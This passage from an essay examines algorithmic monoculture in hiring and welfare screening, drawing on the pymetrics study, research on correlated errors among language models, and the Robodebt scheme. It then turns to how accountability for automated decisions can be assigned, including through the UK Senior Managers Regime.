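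The observed rate of systemic rejection was above the baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them. If each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them. This result has attracted the most attention, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 20 people. The result for four positions is much more reliable because it comes from almost 36,000 people. Some 84% of applicants applied just once, so their outcomes provide no evidence about systemic rejection.

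To test whether the unlucky applicants had simply chosen the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through models they had never applied to. This was possible because the models always give the same answer to the same data. The results covered 939 people and 495 models, and everyone was recommended by at least 52 of them. Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to a more plausible set, made up of models that shared at least one applicant with the models the person had really faced. These sets contained 145 models on average. When people applied to models drawn at random from their sets, they had to make 25 applications before the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. A recommendation also only puts the application in front of a recruiter,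 who may still reject it.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Some of those firms probably used screening software, but they are unlikely to have shared one vendor. The baseline predicted systemic rejection well in this experiment. Of the fictitious applicants with four applications, 28.9% got no reply from any firm, compared with an expected 33.3%. Across all numbers of applications, a statistical test found no significant departure from independence. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening.

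This contrast is weaker than it looks because Kline's team made its fictitious applicants equally appealing in order to isolate discrimination. The same résumé generally didn't go to several firms, so the reanalysis had to treat résumés that shared a name, race, gender and several other features as one applicant. The firms therefore had few differences in quality to agree about. The people who played the pymetrics games did differ in quality, like the strong and weak applicants above, so independent recruiters would probably also have rejected some of them repeatedly. It is still unknown how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor and how much from the applicants.

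The study acknowledges other limits. Its data came from one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads résumés. The data did not show whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well, whether the models were any good at picking employees, or who was finally hired. The study did establish that ten applications to this vendor's clients did not give an applicant ten independent chances.

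They also found racial disparities that did not show in the vendor's overall figures. American regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants, which is well within the rule. But the models' recommendations broke the rule for Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

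### When the number of jobs is fixed

The calculation with four employers gives the number of people who pass a screen, but employers don't hire everyone who passes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make this their main reply to the argument from systemic rejection. Raghavan co-authored the 2021 model, so he is not hostile to the worry about monoculture. If 100 people compete for 40 jobs and the employers fill them all, 60 people go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though monoculture changes who those 60 are. Polyculture can get more people hired in a model only if the model includes more jobs.

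They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 choosing first. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. Under monoculture there are six possible rankings, and C misses out in the two that put C last. That is a probability of one third. Under polyculture each firm has its own ranking, which makes 36 possible pairs. C misses out in two ways:

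- Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its six rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three of its six), which covers 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C, which covers another 6.

Twelve pairs out of 36 is again one third. Under polyculture, a second algorithm evaluates C, but C can also lose in new ways. With enough firms, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second may not be hired at all, because each firm may have a different favourite.

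The same reasoning applies to groups. Hedden and Raghavan find that whether a single algorithm (monoculture) or many (polyculture) is more likely to exclude an entire group depends on what one assumes. Monoculture is worse if every available algorithm ranks some group or other at the very bottom. If none does, only polyculture could exclude an entire group, because a group can miss out under polyculture without being at the bottom of any list. They add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect. The pymetrics study supports this, since the researchers could see the pattern across 156 employers only because one company held all the records.

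Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture keeps the same people out of work year after year. If Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, and each hires one person, A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again. If the firms had shared an algorithm and it ranked a different candidate last the next year, a different person would have been unemployed.

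These arguments are convincing for jobs, and roughly for loans and university places, which are also limited in number. They don't carry over to most public benefits. A housing office normally has to pay everyone who qualifies, so wrongly refusing one person doesn't free up a place for another. If three agencies that pay for housing, childcare and disability each wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims, and their mistakes are independent, about 14% of families who claim all three lose at least one payment, but only about one in 8,000 loses all three. If the agencies share one score, 5% of families lose all three and the rest lose none. The number of wrongly refused payments is the same, but monoculture concentrates them on fewer families, and losing three sources of income at once is probably much more than three times as bad as losing one.

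The pymetrics records are evidence against the assumption that each employer judges an applicant afresh. But they stop at the recommendation, so they neither support nor undermine this theoretical reply's claim that monoculture leaves the number of jobless people unchanged, and they don't show who would have been hired if the 156 employers had used different vendors. Hedden and Raghavan think that passing a screen is worth little unless it leads to a job, apart from some encouragement and perhaps practice at interviews. That seems right as far as income goes, but for applicants who care whether a human ever considers their case, having to send 25 applications instead of 10 is a real burden.

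### Applicants' efforts and employers' information

Monoculture might also leave people with less power to improve their prospects. Under polyculture, a rejected applicant can rewrite the application and do better at the next firm. If one platform scores each person permanently, effort after the first rejection achieves nothing. Hedden and Raghavan raise this objection but reply that it caricatures algorithmic scoring, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications or recent work. However, pymetrics was fairly close to the system they call a caricature, because its clients' models relied on the same stored gameplay for up to 330 days.

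Their better answer is that polyculture favours people who can send many applications, and those people tend to be richer. Monoculture, by contrast, has the drawback that an applicant who learns to score well on the one algorithm benefits everywhere, even without becoming better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that considerations of agency favour neither system in general.

They take the argument from information more seriously. Several algorithms with different data together hold more information than any one of them, and a market in which firms use them all can draw on that information. But a single algorithm could also pool it by combining the models into an ensemble, the simplest kind of which averages their scores.

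Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates of varying quality, which firms could estimate only with some error. Hires were best under the ensemble, slightly worse under polyculture and clearly worse under an ordinary monoculture with a single estimate for each candidate. The ensemble uses all the pooled information in each decision, while polyculture uses only part of it.

In a further simulation, firms learned over 200 rounds of hiring from how each employee performed. Under these conditions, a good candidate who makes a poor first impression may never get a chance to correct it. Polyculture found good people more reliably than ordinary monoculture did, because different firms tried different candidates. The ensemble again produced the best hires overall. Both simulations assumed that the polyculture firms' errors were independent, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call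 implausible. They also doubt that a real ensemble is practical, because someone would have to collect every firm's data and keep every firm's model running, or ask every recruiter for an opinion.

### Several suppliers may share one judgement

Buying from different suppliers protects people only if the suppliers' systems make different mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues tested in 2022 whether systems that share training data or an underlying model tend to fail the same people. On three datasets that researchers use to study fairness, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Adjusting only a final layer on top of it made failures coincide more than retraining the whole model did. Products built on the same foundation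 model can therefore differ quite a lot, depending on how their developers adapt it.

Employers increasingly use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read job applications. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

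When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Some of this agreement may arise simply because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. Even so, a buyer who picks the two most accurate models on the market may well get two that make the same mistakes.

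Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been clearly unsuited to the job.

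When the simulation filled a fixed number of jobs, the results reversed, much as one would expect from Hedden and Raghavan's argument. There were 60 applicants for 30 jobs, so the number left without work could not depend on the software. Applicants who got jobs under a single shared model got employers they liked better, because the same favoured applicants received many offers and could choose among them. Sending 30 applications instead of one made applicants about twice as likely to find a job under the shared model, but about seven times as likely when firms ranked people independently at random. Employers got the best staff when they used the newest models from several companies. Those models agreed with each other more than a random selection did, but their accuracy mattered more to employers than variety.

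*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, September 2026) examines where the agreement comes from by comparing two versions of ten openly available models, each from a different provider. The base version has only learned to predict text, while the other has also gone through post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers they want. The researchers gave each model a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and asked it to choose one for an interview. They varied one candidate's name to suggest race and gender, and the graduation date to suggest an age either below 35 or above 45. With 76 occupations, ten pairs of candidates for each, eight demographic versions and 20 repetitions, every model made 121,600 choices.

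The study counts a candidate as excluded when at least nine of the ten models usually prefer the rival. Random choices would have excluded about 1% of candidates, and identical models about half. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the post-trained models 17.3%. Most of the increase came from models agreeing about skills and experience, which is what employers want from them. But post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older candidates, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35.

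The exclusion rates don't estimate unemployment, because they come from contests between two candidates in which one always has to lose. The candidates were short lists of traits instead of full résumés, and each model had to be small enough to run on a single processor. Kim's newest models date from 2024, so neither study covers the most capable systems of 2026. The finding about age is still the more worrying of the two, because an older applicant could face the same prejudice from ten suppliers that have never shared code. Kline's experiment had found racial discrimination concentrated in some firms and much weaker in others, so applicants could still look for work at firms that discriminated less.

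### Randomised selection

Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel would rather have each firm add some randomness to its own screening than rely on a variety of fixed algorithms. She argues that the people whom monoculture shuts out could reasonably object to it if an alternative would shut out fewer people and add little burden. In the example with four employers and one shared model, suppose each employer also shortlists a random tenth of the people the model rejects. Someone the model rejects then has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being rejected by all four employers, and systemic rejection falls from 40% of all applicants to 26%. For every hundred applications it receives, each employer must either read four more or drop four people whom the model preferred.

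This is cheap, and it works even when every supplier's model has the same flaw. An employer can also use it to check whether the model underrates people, just as a benefits panel can use a random sample of withheld claims.

The philosopher John Broome holds that it is fairer to give people with unequal claims to something unequal chances of getting it than to always choose the strongest claimant. Hedden and Raghavan find this far from obvious, and point out that even if Broome is right, a lottery with the wrong odds can be less fair than no lottery. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one is closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin. This is a good argument against large amounts of randomness, but it hardly applies to a random tenth of the rejected pile. The limits are stricter for benefits, where an office can't refuse a valid claim by lot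 but can choose at random which refusals a person will review.

### Ensembles and the choice of supplier

An ensemble improves accuracy only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If each of *n* models has error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average score has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Ten models with uncorrelated errors cut the variance to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models cut it only to 55%, and adding more never brings it below half. Kim's findings suggest that an ensemble of leading language models would improve accuracy less than its size implies.

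Even a very accurate ensemble is still a single system. Whoever runs it can change the threshold for everyone at once, and a technical failure could stop decisions everywhere on the same day. Hedden and Raghavan compare systems mainly by who gets hired and how good they are, so these drawbacks barely affect their conclusion. They matter more to anyone who, like Pettit, objects to unchecked power even when its holder uses it well. A sensible compromise might be for each employer or agency to build its own small ensemble, with none serving the whole market.

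Buyers can also choose suppliers whose systems decide differently, which they can test by running the competing systems on the same past cases. This is a better guide than the number of suppliers in a market because, as Bommasani and colleagues warn, one company's models may vary while different companies' models may reject the same people. If two systems each reject 40% of people and judge independently, both would reject the same person in 16% of cases. If they both reject the same person in 38% of cases, the second supplier adds almost nothing. Bone and colleagues want regulators to carry out standard audits of this kind across firms, since no firm can compare its biases with everyone else's on its own. They also advise firms to use their own data for post-training instead of the common public datasets.

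A single agency can use two systems by refusing a claim only when both would refuse it. Suppose each system wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims and wrongly passes 10% of invalid ones. If their errors are independent, wrongful refusals fall to 1%, but wrongful payments rise to 19%. If the two systems make the same errors, both figures stay at 10% and the agency pays for a second system that changes no decisions. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, the same judgement used to set the threshold for refusing claims. Using more suppliers also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a mistake.

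### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission designates because they run very large services such as search engines, app stores or operating systems. A gatekeeper may not favour its own products over rivals' in search rankings, or combine people's personal data from different services without their consent. It must let competitors' software work with its operating system as well as its own software does, and must make switching and moving data easier.

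The Act's list of services includes virtual assistants and cloud computing, but as passed it has no separate category for AI models or chatbots. A chatbot comes under the Act only if it counts as one of the listed services or forms part of one. The Commission was required to review the Act's rules by May 2026, including whether to change the list. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open features of its Android operating system to rival AI services, and whether chatbot providers can claim access to data from Google's search engine.

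These duties can help new suppliers survive, which polyculture in consumer services depends on. They do much less for job applicants or claimants. A specialised hiring vendor like pymetrics is not a gatekeeper under the Act, however many employers rely on it. The Act also does not require competing systems to reach different judgements, so a market could comply fully and still offer ten assistants that all rank the same older applicant last.

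## Naming a person who answers for the decision

When an office wrongly refuses a claim because of a score bought from a supplier, the office can blame the supplier's model, the supplier can blame the office's threshold, and both can blame the data. Naming one person in advance ensures that someone has to answer for the decision. That person does not need to have seen the file, but must be able to explain why the system refuses people like this claimant, and must stand to lose something if the explanation is bad.

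### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The definition is deliberately narrow, so it excludes a conscientious official whom nobody ever questions.

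Suppose a caseworker refuses a housing claim and the claimant appeals to a tribunal. The caseworker explains that the declared rent didn't match the lease. The tribunal asks whether she checked for a recent rent rise, decides that she should have, and orders the office to pay. If she keeps making the same mistake, her manager may move her to other work.

Now suppose a score of 0.3 triggered the refusal. The caseworker can report the score but can't explain it. The supplier's engineers could explain the formula, but they have no duty to answer to the tribunal and didn't choose the threshold. The head of the office chose the threshold two years ago and has never seen the claim. Automation has left the people who have a duty to explain the decision unable to do so, and the later steps depend on that explanation. The tribunal can still order the office to pay this claimant, but it can't tell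 whether the next hundred will be treated the same way, and any penalty would rest on a guess about who was at fault.

Naming a person repairs this only if the duty and the ability end up in the same hands.

### Nobody, too many people, or the wrong person

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. A machine that goes on learning while in use follows rules that its makers didn't write and that neither they nor its operators can predict.

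The argument takes too little account of the decision to use the machine. A dog's owner can't predict everything the dog will do, but can keep it on a lead. Someone who puts an unpredictable system in charge of rent payments can also answer for that choice, at least by paying for the damage. And many scoring models stop learning before an office installs them, so engineers can test them on past cases first.

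Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. If the decision causes harm, each official could have foreseen part of it, but none did enough to seem responsible for the whole.

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator in a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

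The same 500 wrongful refusals could fit any of these accounts:

- The model retrained itself on live data and changed in a way that no reasonable test would have caught. This is Matthias's gap, and the remedy is for someone to accept the risk before launch or not to launch.
- The supplier left out seasonal income, an analyst set the threshold too high, a lawyer had an hour to read the contract and a director signed it. Many hands were at work, and dividing up the responsibilities beforehand would help.
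- The office disciplines a caseworker for approving the refusals, although she had four minutes for each file and couldn't see how the score worked. She is in the crumple zone, and the blame should move to whoever set her workload and chose the software.

Naming a person who answers for a decision helps most when so many people contributed to it that responsibility is hard to assign. It does little when the problem is that the automated system behaves unpredictably. If the office names the caseworker, it formalises a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for failures of a system they had little control over.

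### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) gives two conditions for checking whether the office has named the right person. The paper is mainly about weapons and self-driving cars, but the conditions also apply to a benefits score.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reason for paying housing benefit is that a family can't afford its rent, the system's score should change when the family's ability to pay changes. The system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and its likely effects, and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

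The caseworker with four minutes per file doesn't meet the tracing condition because she doesn't understand the score. The supplier's chief engineer understands it but may know nothing about evictions, and probably doesn't expect tenants to be angry at him. A benefits director could meet the condition if she has seen test results, knows how often the score is wrong, and accepted the post knowing she would answer for it.

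Tracking is a property of the system, so even a perfectly informed director can't make up for a score that leaves out the relevant facts. She can only change the score or switch it off, so she needs the authority to do so. The conditions also don't specify how much understanding is enough, and several people may meet the tracing condition at once, so the conditions are more useful for ruling out a candidate than for choosing between two good ones.

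### How Robodebt produced false debts

Under the scheme popularly called Robodebt, the Australian government claimed back welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and the underlying law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme came about.

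According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), software compared the income people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had told the tax office. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period. It recorded an overpayment wherever the average was higher than the benefit rules allowed.

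Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She correctly reports no income during her 13 fortnights on benefit, so she owes nothing. But her employer has reported A$26,000 for the whole year, and the software divides this evenly into A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. It calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each fortnight on benefit and issues a debt of A$5,850, which a 10% penalty raises to A$6,435.

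Australian law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so that support would reach them when they needed it. The scheme failed the tracking condition because the software would have produced the same averages however the woman's A$26,000 was spread over the year.

Human Services had compared tax records with declared income for years, but officers used to review only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and then the employer before raising a debt. The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. People had to disprove debts from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. In trials, only about 40% of people got in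 touch, so the department could have expected income averaging to decide most cases.

Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't explain Robodebt, because the scheme's central flaw was income averaging, a simple division that people could see was wrong without understanding machine learning. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, warned about averaging in 2017 and remembers thinking that "they can't possibly have done that".

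### Who knew

Social Services' lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. That same year, Human Services compared averaged debts with ones that officers had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the briefing and agreed that officials should work on the change. By 3 March the Cabinet paper said that no legislation was necessary, and it didn't mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

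The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how this could happen without everyone involved lying. Two of the scheme's designers, who were not lawyers, sincerely believed that averaging was nothing new because officers had long used it as a last resort. They saw no difference in principle between averaging after an officer had searched for better evidence and averaging because a letter had gone unanswered. Two policy officials at Social Services at first thought the law would have to be amended, but changed their minds within weeks. Their deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, believed for a time that the scheme didn't involve averaging. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told her colleagues that it wouldn't, although the Commission found he knew it would.

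The Ombudsman's outside check also failed. When he investigated in 2017, officials gave his office an incomplete and misleading account of the legal advice, and he concluded that the scheme was lawful. It continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful.

This looks like the problem of many hands combined with deception. Dividing the work between two departments let each rely on the other's assurances, and some officials used that reliance to hide awkward facts from the people who were supposed to assess them.

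### Who answered

The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body and named them in a chapter that stayed sealed until 2026. The two inquiries reached very different conclusions.

| Person and post | What the Royal Commission concluded | What the anti-corruption inquiry concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet paper was misleading and did nothing to correct it | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services officials in 2015 |
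| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice, then overstated the case for averaging | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Was knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet, and acted to keep the scheme's illegality from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
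| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | May have known that the Cabinet paper was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

The inquiries differed over Morrison. The Royal Commission stressed that he had signed a briefing that said legislation was necessary, then took a paper to Cabinet that said it was not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that the paper was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio, which ministers dealt with over several weeks in meetings of four to six hours. They worked from short summaries and relied on departmental heads, who had signed to confirm that each proposal met the requirements. If Morrison had asked what had changed, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme better, and he could reasonably have accepted that. Morrison (2026) welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection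 of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*.

This is persuasive on dishonesty, which was the question the inquiry had to answer. It is uncomfortable, though, that ministers were formally responsible for the accuracy of what they took to Cabinet when nobody expected them to be able to check it. The head of Social Services had also signed, relying on what his staff believed. The scheme had named people at the top, but they signed and passed each other's assurances upwards without anyone testing them.

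The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that serious maladministration is often not corruption. It quoted Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement of the class action against the government. He found that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

### What followed

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a briefing by Australia's banking regulator, the government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019. In 2020 it settled the class action and cut to zero every debt that had relied on averaging, and Morrison apologised that June. The people affected got back what they had paid, but compensation was small, and SBS News reported that about 45% of those who received it got less than A$100. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further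 A$475 million, after lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the Royal Commission. No settlement could be adequate for some families, because the scheme was linked to several suicides, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

Individuals faced lighter consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but it couldn't punish those who had left. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law so that former staff and agency heads could face a formal disciplinary declaration. Withnell and Wilson had both retired by the time of the corruption findings. Neither will face prosecution, because the admissible evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

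Part of the reason is the legal protection given to witnesses in such inquiries. Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"* explains that an anti-corruption body can compel people to give answers that incriminate them, but prosecutors can't then use those answers against them. Australia got a fuller explanation in exchange for weaker consequences. In Bovens's terms, a forum designed to find out what happened may be poorly suited to punishing anybody.

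The hearings were also private. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, objects that public questioning by a similar body in New South Wales did not prevent politicians from later being convicted. The point is fair, but public hearings would not have made compelled answers admissible.

The recommendations officials have carried out deal mainly with information. Budget proposals must now include legal advice on whether they need legislation, and agencies have a duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme in its original form.

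Progress on explaining automated decisions to the public has been slower. The Royal Commission recommended that departments state on their websites where they use automation and publish the underlying rules for experts to examine. Such disclosure matters because a forum can hardly ask who answers for an automated decision if it doesn't know the decision was automated. In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and ten didn't mention automation at all, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

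### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain has tried to establish who is responsible for what in financial firms before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime began in banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, enforce it.

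A regulator has to approve each senior manager before they start. The firm submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that manager answers for, and larger firms also keep a map showing how all the statements fit together. These documents should make gaps and overlaps visible before they cause harm. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that part of the business. It can fine or ban the manager if it proves that they didn't take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament originally wanted to make managers prove that they had taken these steps, but dropped the idea in 2016.

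This duty of reasonable steps includes finding things out, so ignorance excuses a manager only if a competent person in the same post would also have been ignorant. If a bank had produced an equivalent of the Robodebt Cabinet paper, the immediate question would have been whose statement of responsibilities covered the lawfulness of the calculation.

There have been few enforcement cases. In the best-known early case, which did not involve technology, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The case most relevant to automated decisions is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 the PRA fined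 Abarca £81,620. It found that he had relied on the main supplier's assurances without doing enough to check that the supplier was ready.

The small number of cases could mean that the regime deters misconduct, that regulators find cases hard to prove, or that regulators prefer to fine firms. When the PRA surveyed firms for a review in 2020, about 95% said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to say this to their regulator, and the survey couldn't show whether customers were better off.

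### Applying the regime to AI

The FCA says the existing rules cover AI. In a 2024 update it explained how the regime applies to AI, and in 2025 it confirmed that it planned no extra rules for the technology. In larger firms, the chief operations officer, who is responsible for technology, and the chief risk officer are usually responsible for AI. Many smaller firms don't have to fill either post. In 2025 the Treasury and the regulators also consulted on simplifying the regime, and the government hoped to halve the burden on firms.

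In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised a "wait and see" approach to AI in financial services, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*. The Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The industry was less keen. *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*, by the law firm Linklaters, notes that new standards would overlap with extensive existing rules and guidance.

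Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the FCA's reply. The FCA pointed to a year of discussions with firms about their use of AI and to a sandbox where firms can experiment with it. It said its 2024 update underpinned these services.

The Committee seems right to want more guidance. What counts as "reasonable steps" depends on what competent managers normally do, and there isn't yet a settled practice for a credit model built on someone else's large language model. It is unclear whether the manager must understand the model, commission an outside test, or only read the supplier's test. Managers who want to comply therefore can't tell how much is enough, and it is easier for a careless manager to argue afterwards that nobody knew what was required. Guidance could fix this without creating a new duty.

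Suppliers are harder to deal with because the person who answers for a decision works at the bank, while most of the knowledge about the model is at the company that built it, much as in Abarca's case. The Committee also wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud providers under a separate regime for critical suppliers before the end of 2026. That would give regulators direct access to the people who can explain the technology.

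Even a perfect version of the regime would leave out the customer, because the senior manager answers to the regulator. A customer whose loan application the software wrongly rejects may never learn the manager's name.

### Scapegoats

One objection, suggested by Elish's argument, is that an organisation that has to name someone will name the person it can most easily do without. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor supervision of the drivers, who had to stay alert through long uneventful stretches.

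Abarca is a less clear example. He was a senior executive with real authority over the project, and checking the supplier was part of his job. On the PRA's account, he meets the tracing condition. But he was the only individual the regulators fined over a failure that also involved a board and a chief executive, and it is reasonable to wonder whether responsibility stopped with him because his title included the word "information".

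Robodebt doesn't fit the objection well. The two officials with corruption findings against them were senior, and the findings concern deliberate deception, which they controlled. The junior compliance officers received little of the official blame. If anyone was in the crumple zone, it was the people on benefits, who were closest to the failure and had the least power over it. The department charged them a penalty for mistakes caused by its own calculations.

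Defenders of named responsibility reply that the person named must also have authority, information and resources. The evidence suggests that they need at least these. The Robodebt ministers had authority but lacked reliable information. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the team that designed the scheme was profoundly ignorant of social security law, did not properly involve its own lawyers and worked to an unrealistic timetable under unreasonable pressure. Telling a team member that they were now personally responsible would have given them good reason to worry without helping them find the mistake.

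These conditions are not enough, however. Withnell knew that averaging was central to the scheme, and Wilson had excellent legal advice and direct access to the head of her department, yet both misled the people entitled to the facts. A person with all three advantages can still expect to do better by keeping quiet.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of psychology experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that people think more self-critically if they know beforehand that they will have to justify how they reached a decision to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards it. Robodebt's officials knew that their ministers wanted savings. Most of the experiments used small laboratory tasks, so they can't prove that a different audience would have saved the scheme,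 but they suggest that the choice of audience matters as much as the choice of the person who answers to it.

For the housing office, this suggests appointing a director who can suspend the score without asking the people whose budget depends on it, and who has money for independent legal advice and regular tests on withheld claims. Before launch, she should have to defend the system to an outside body with direct access to the test results. If no one is willing to take the post on those terms, the score may be too hard to defend.

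## Giving a human reviewer the power to overrule

A director who can suspend the score protects claimants as a group, but she won't see the file of a tenant whose claim scored 0.3. That tenant needs a reviewer, someone inside the organisation who checks an automated output and may overrule it. In principle, a reviewer who can reverse both refusals and grants has more power than any member of the benefits panel, because she decides every case alone.

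### What a real veto needs

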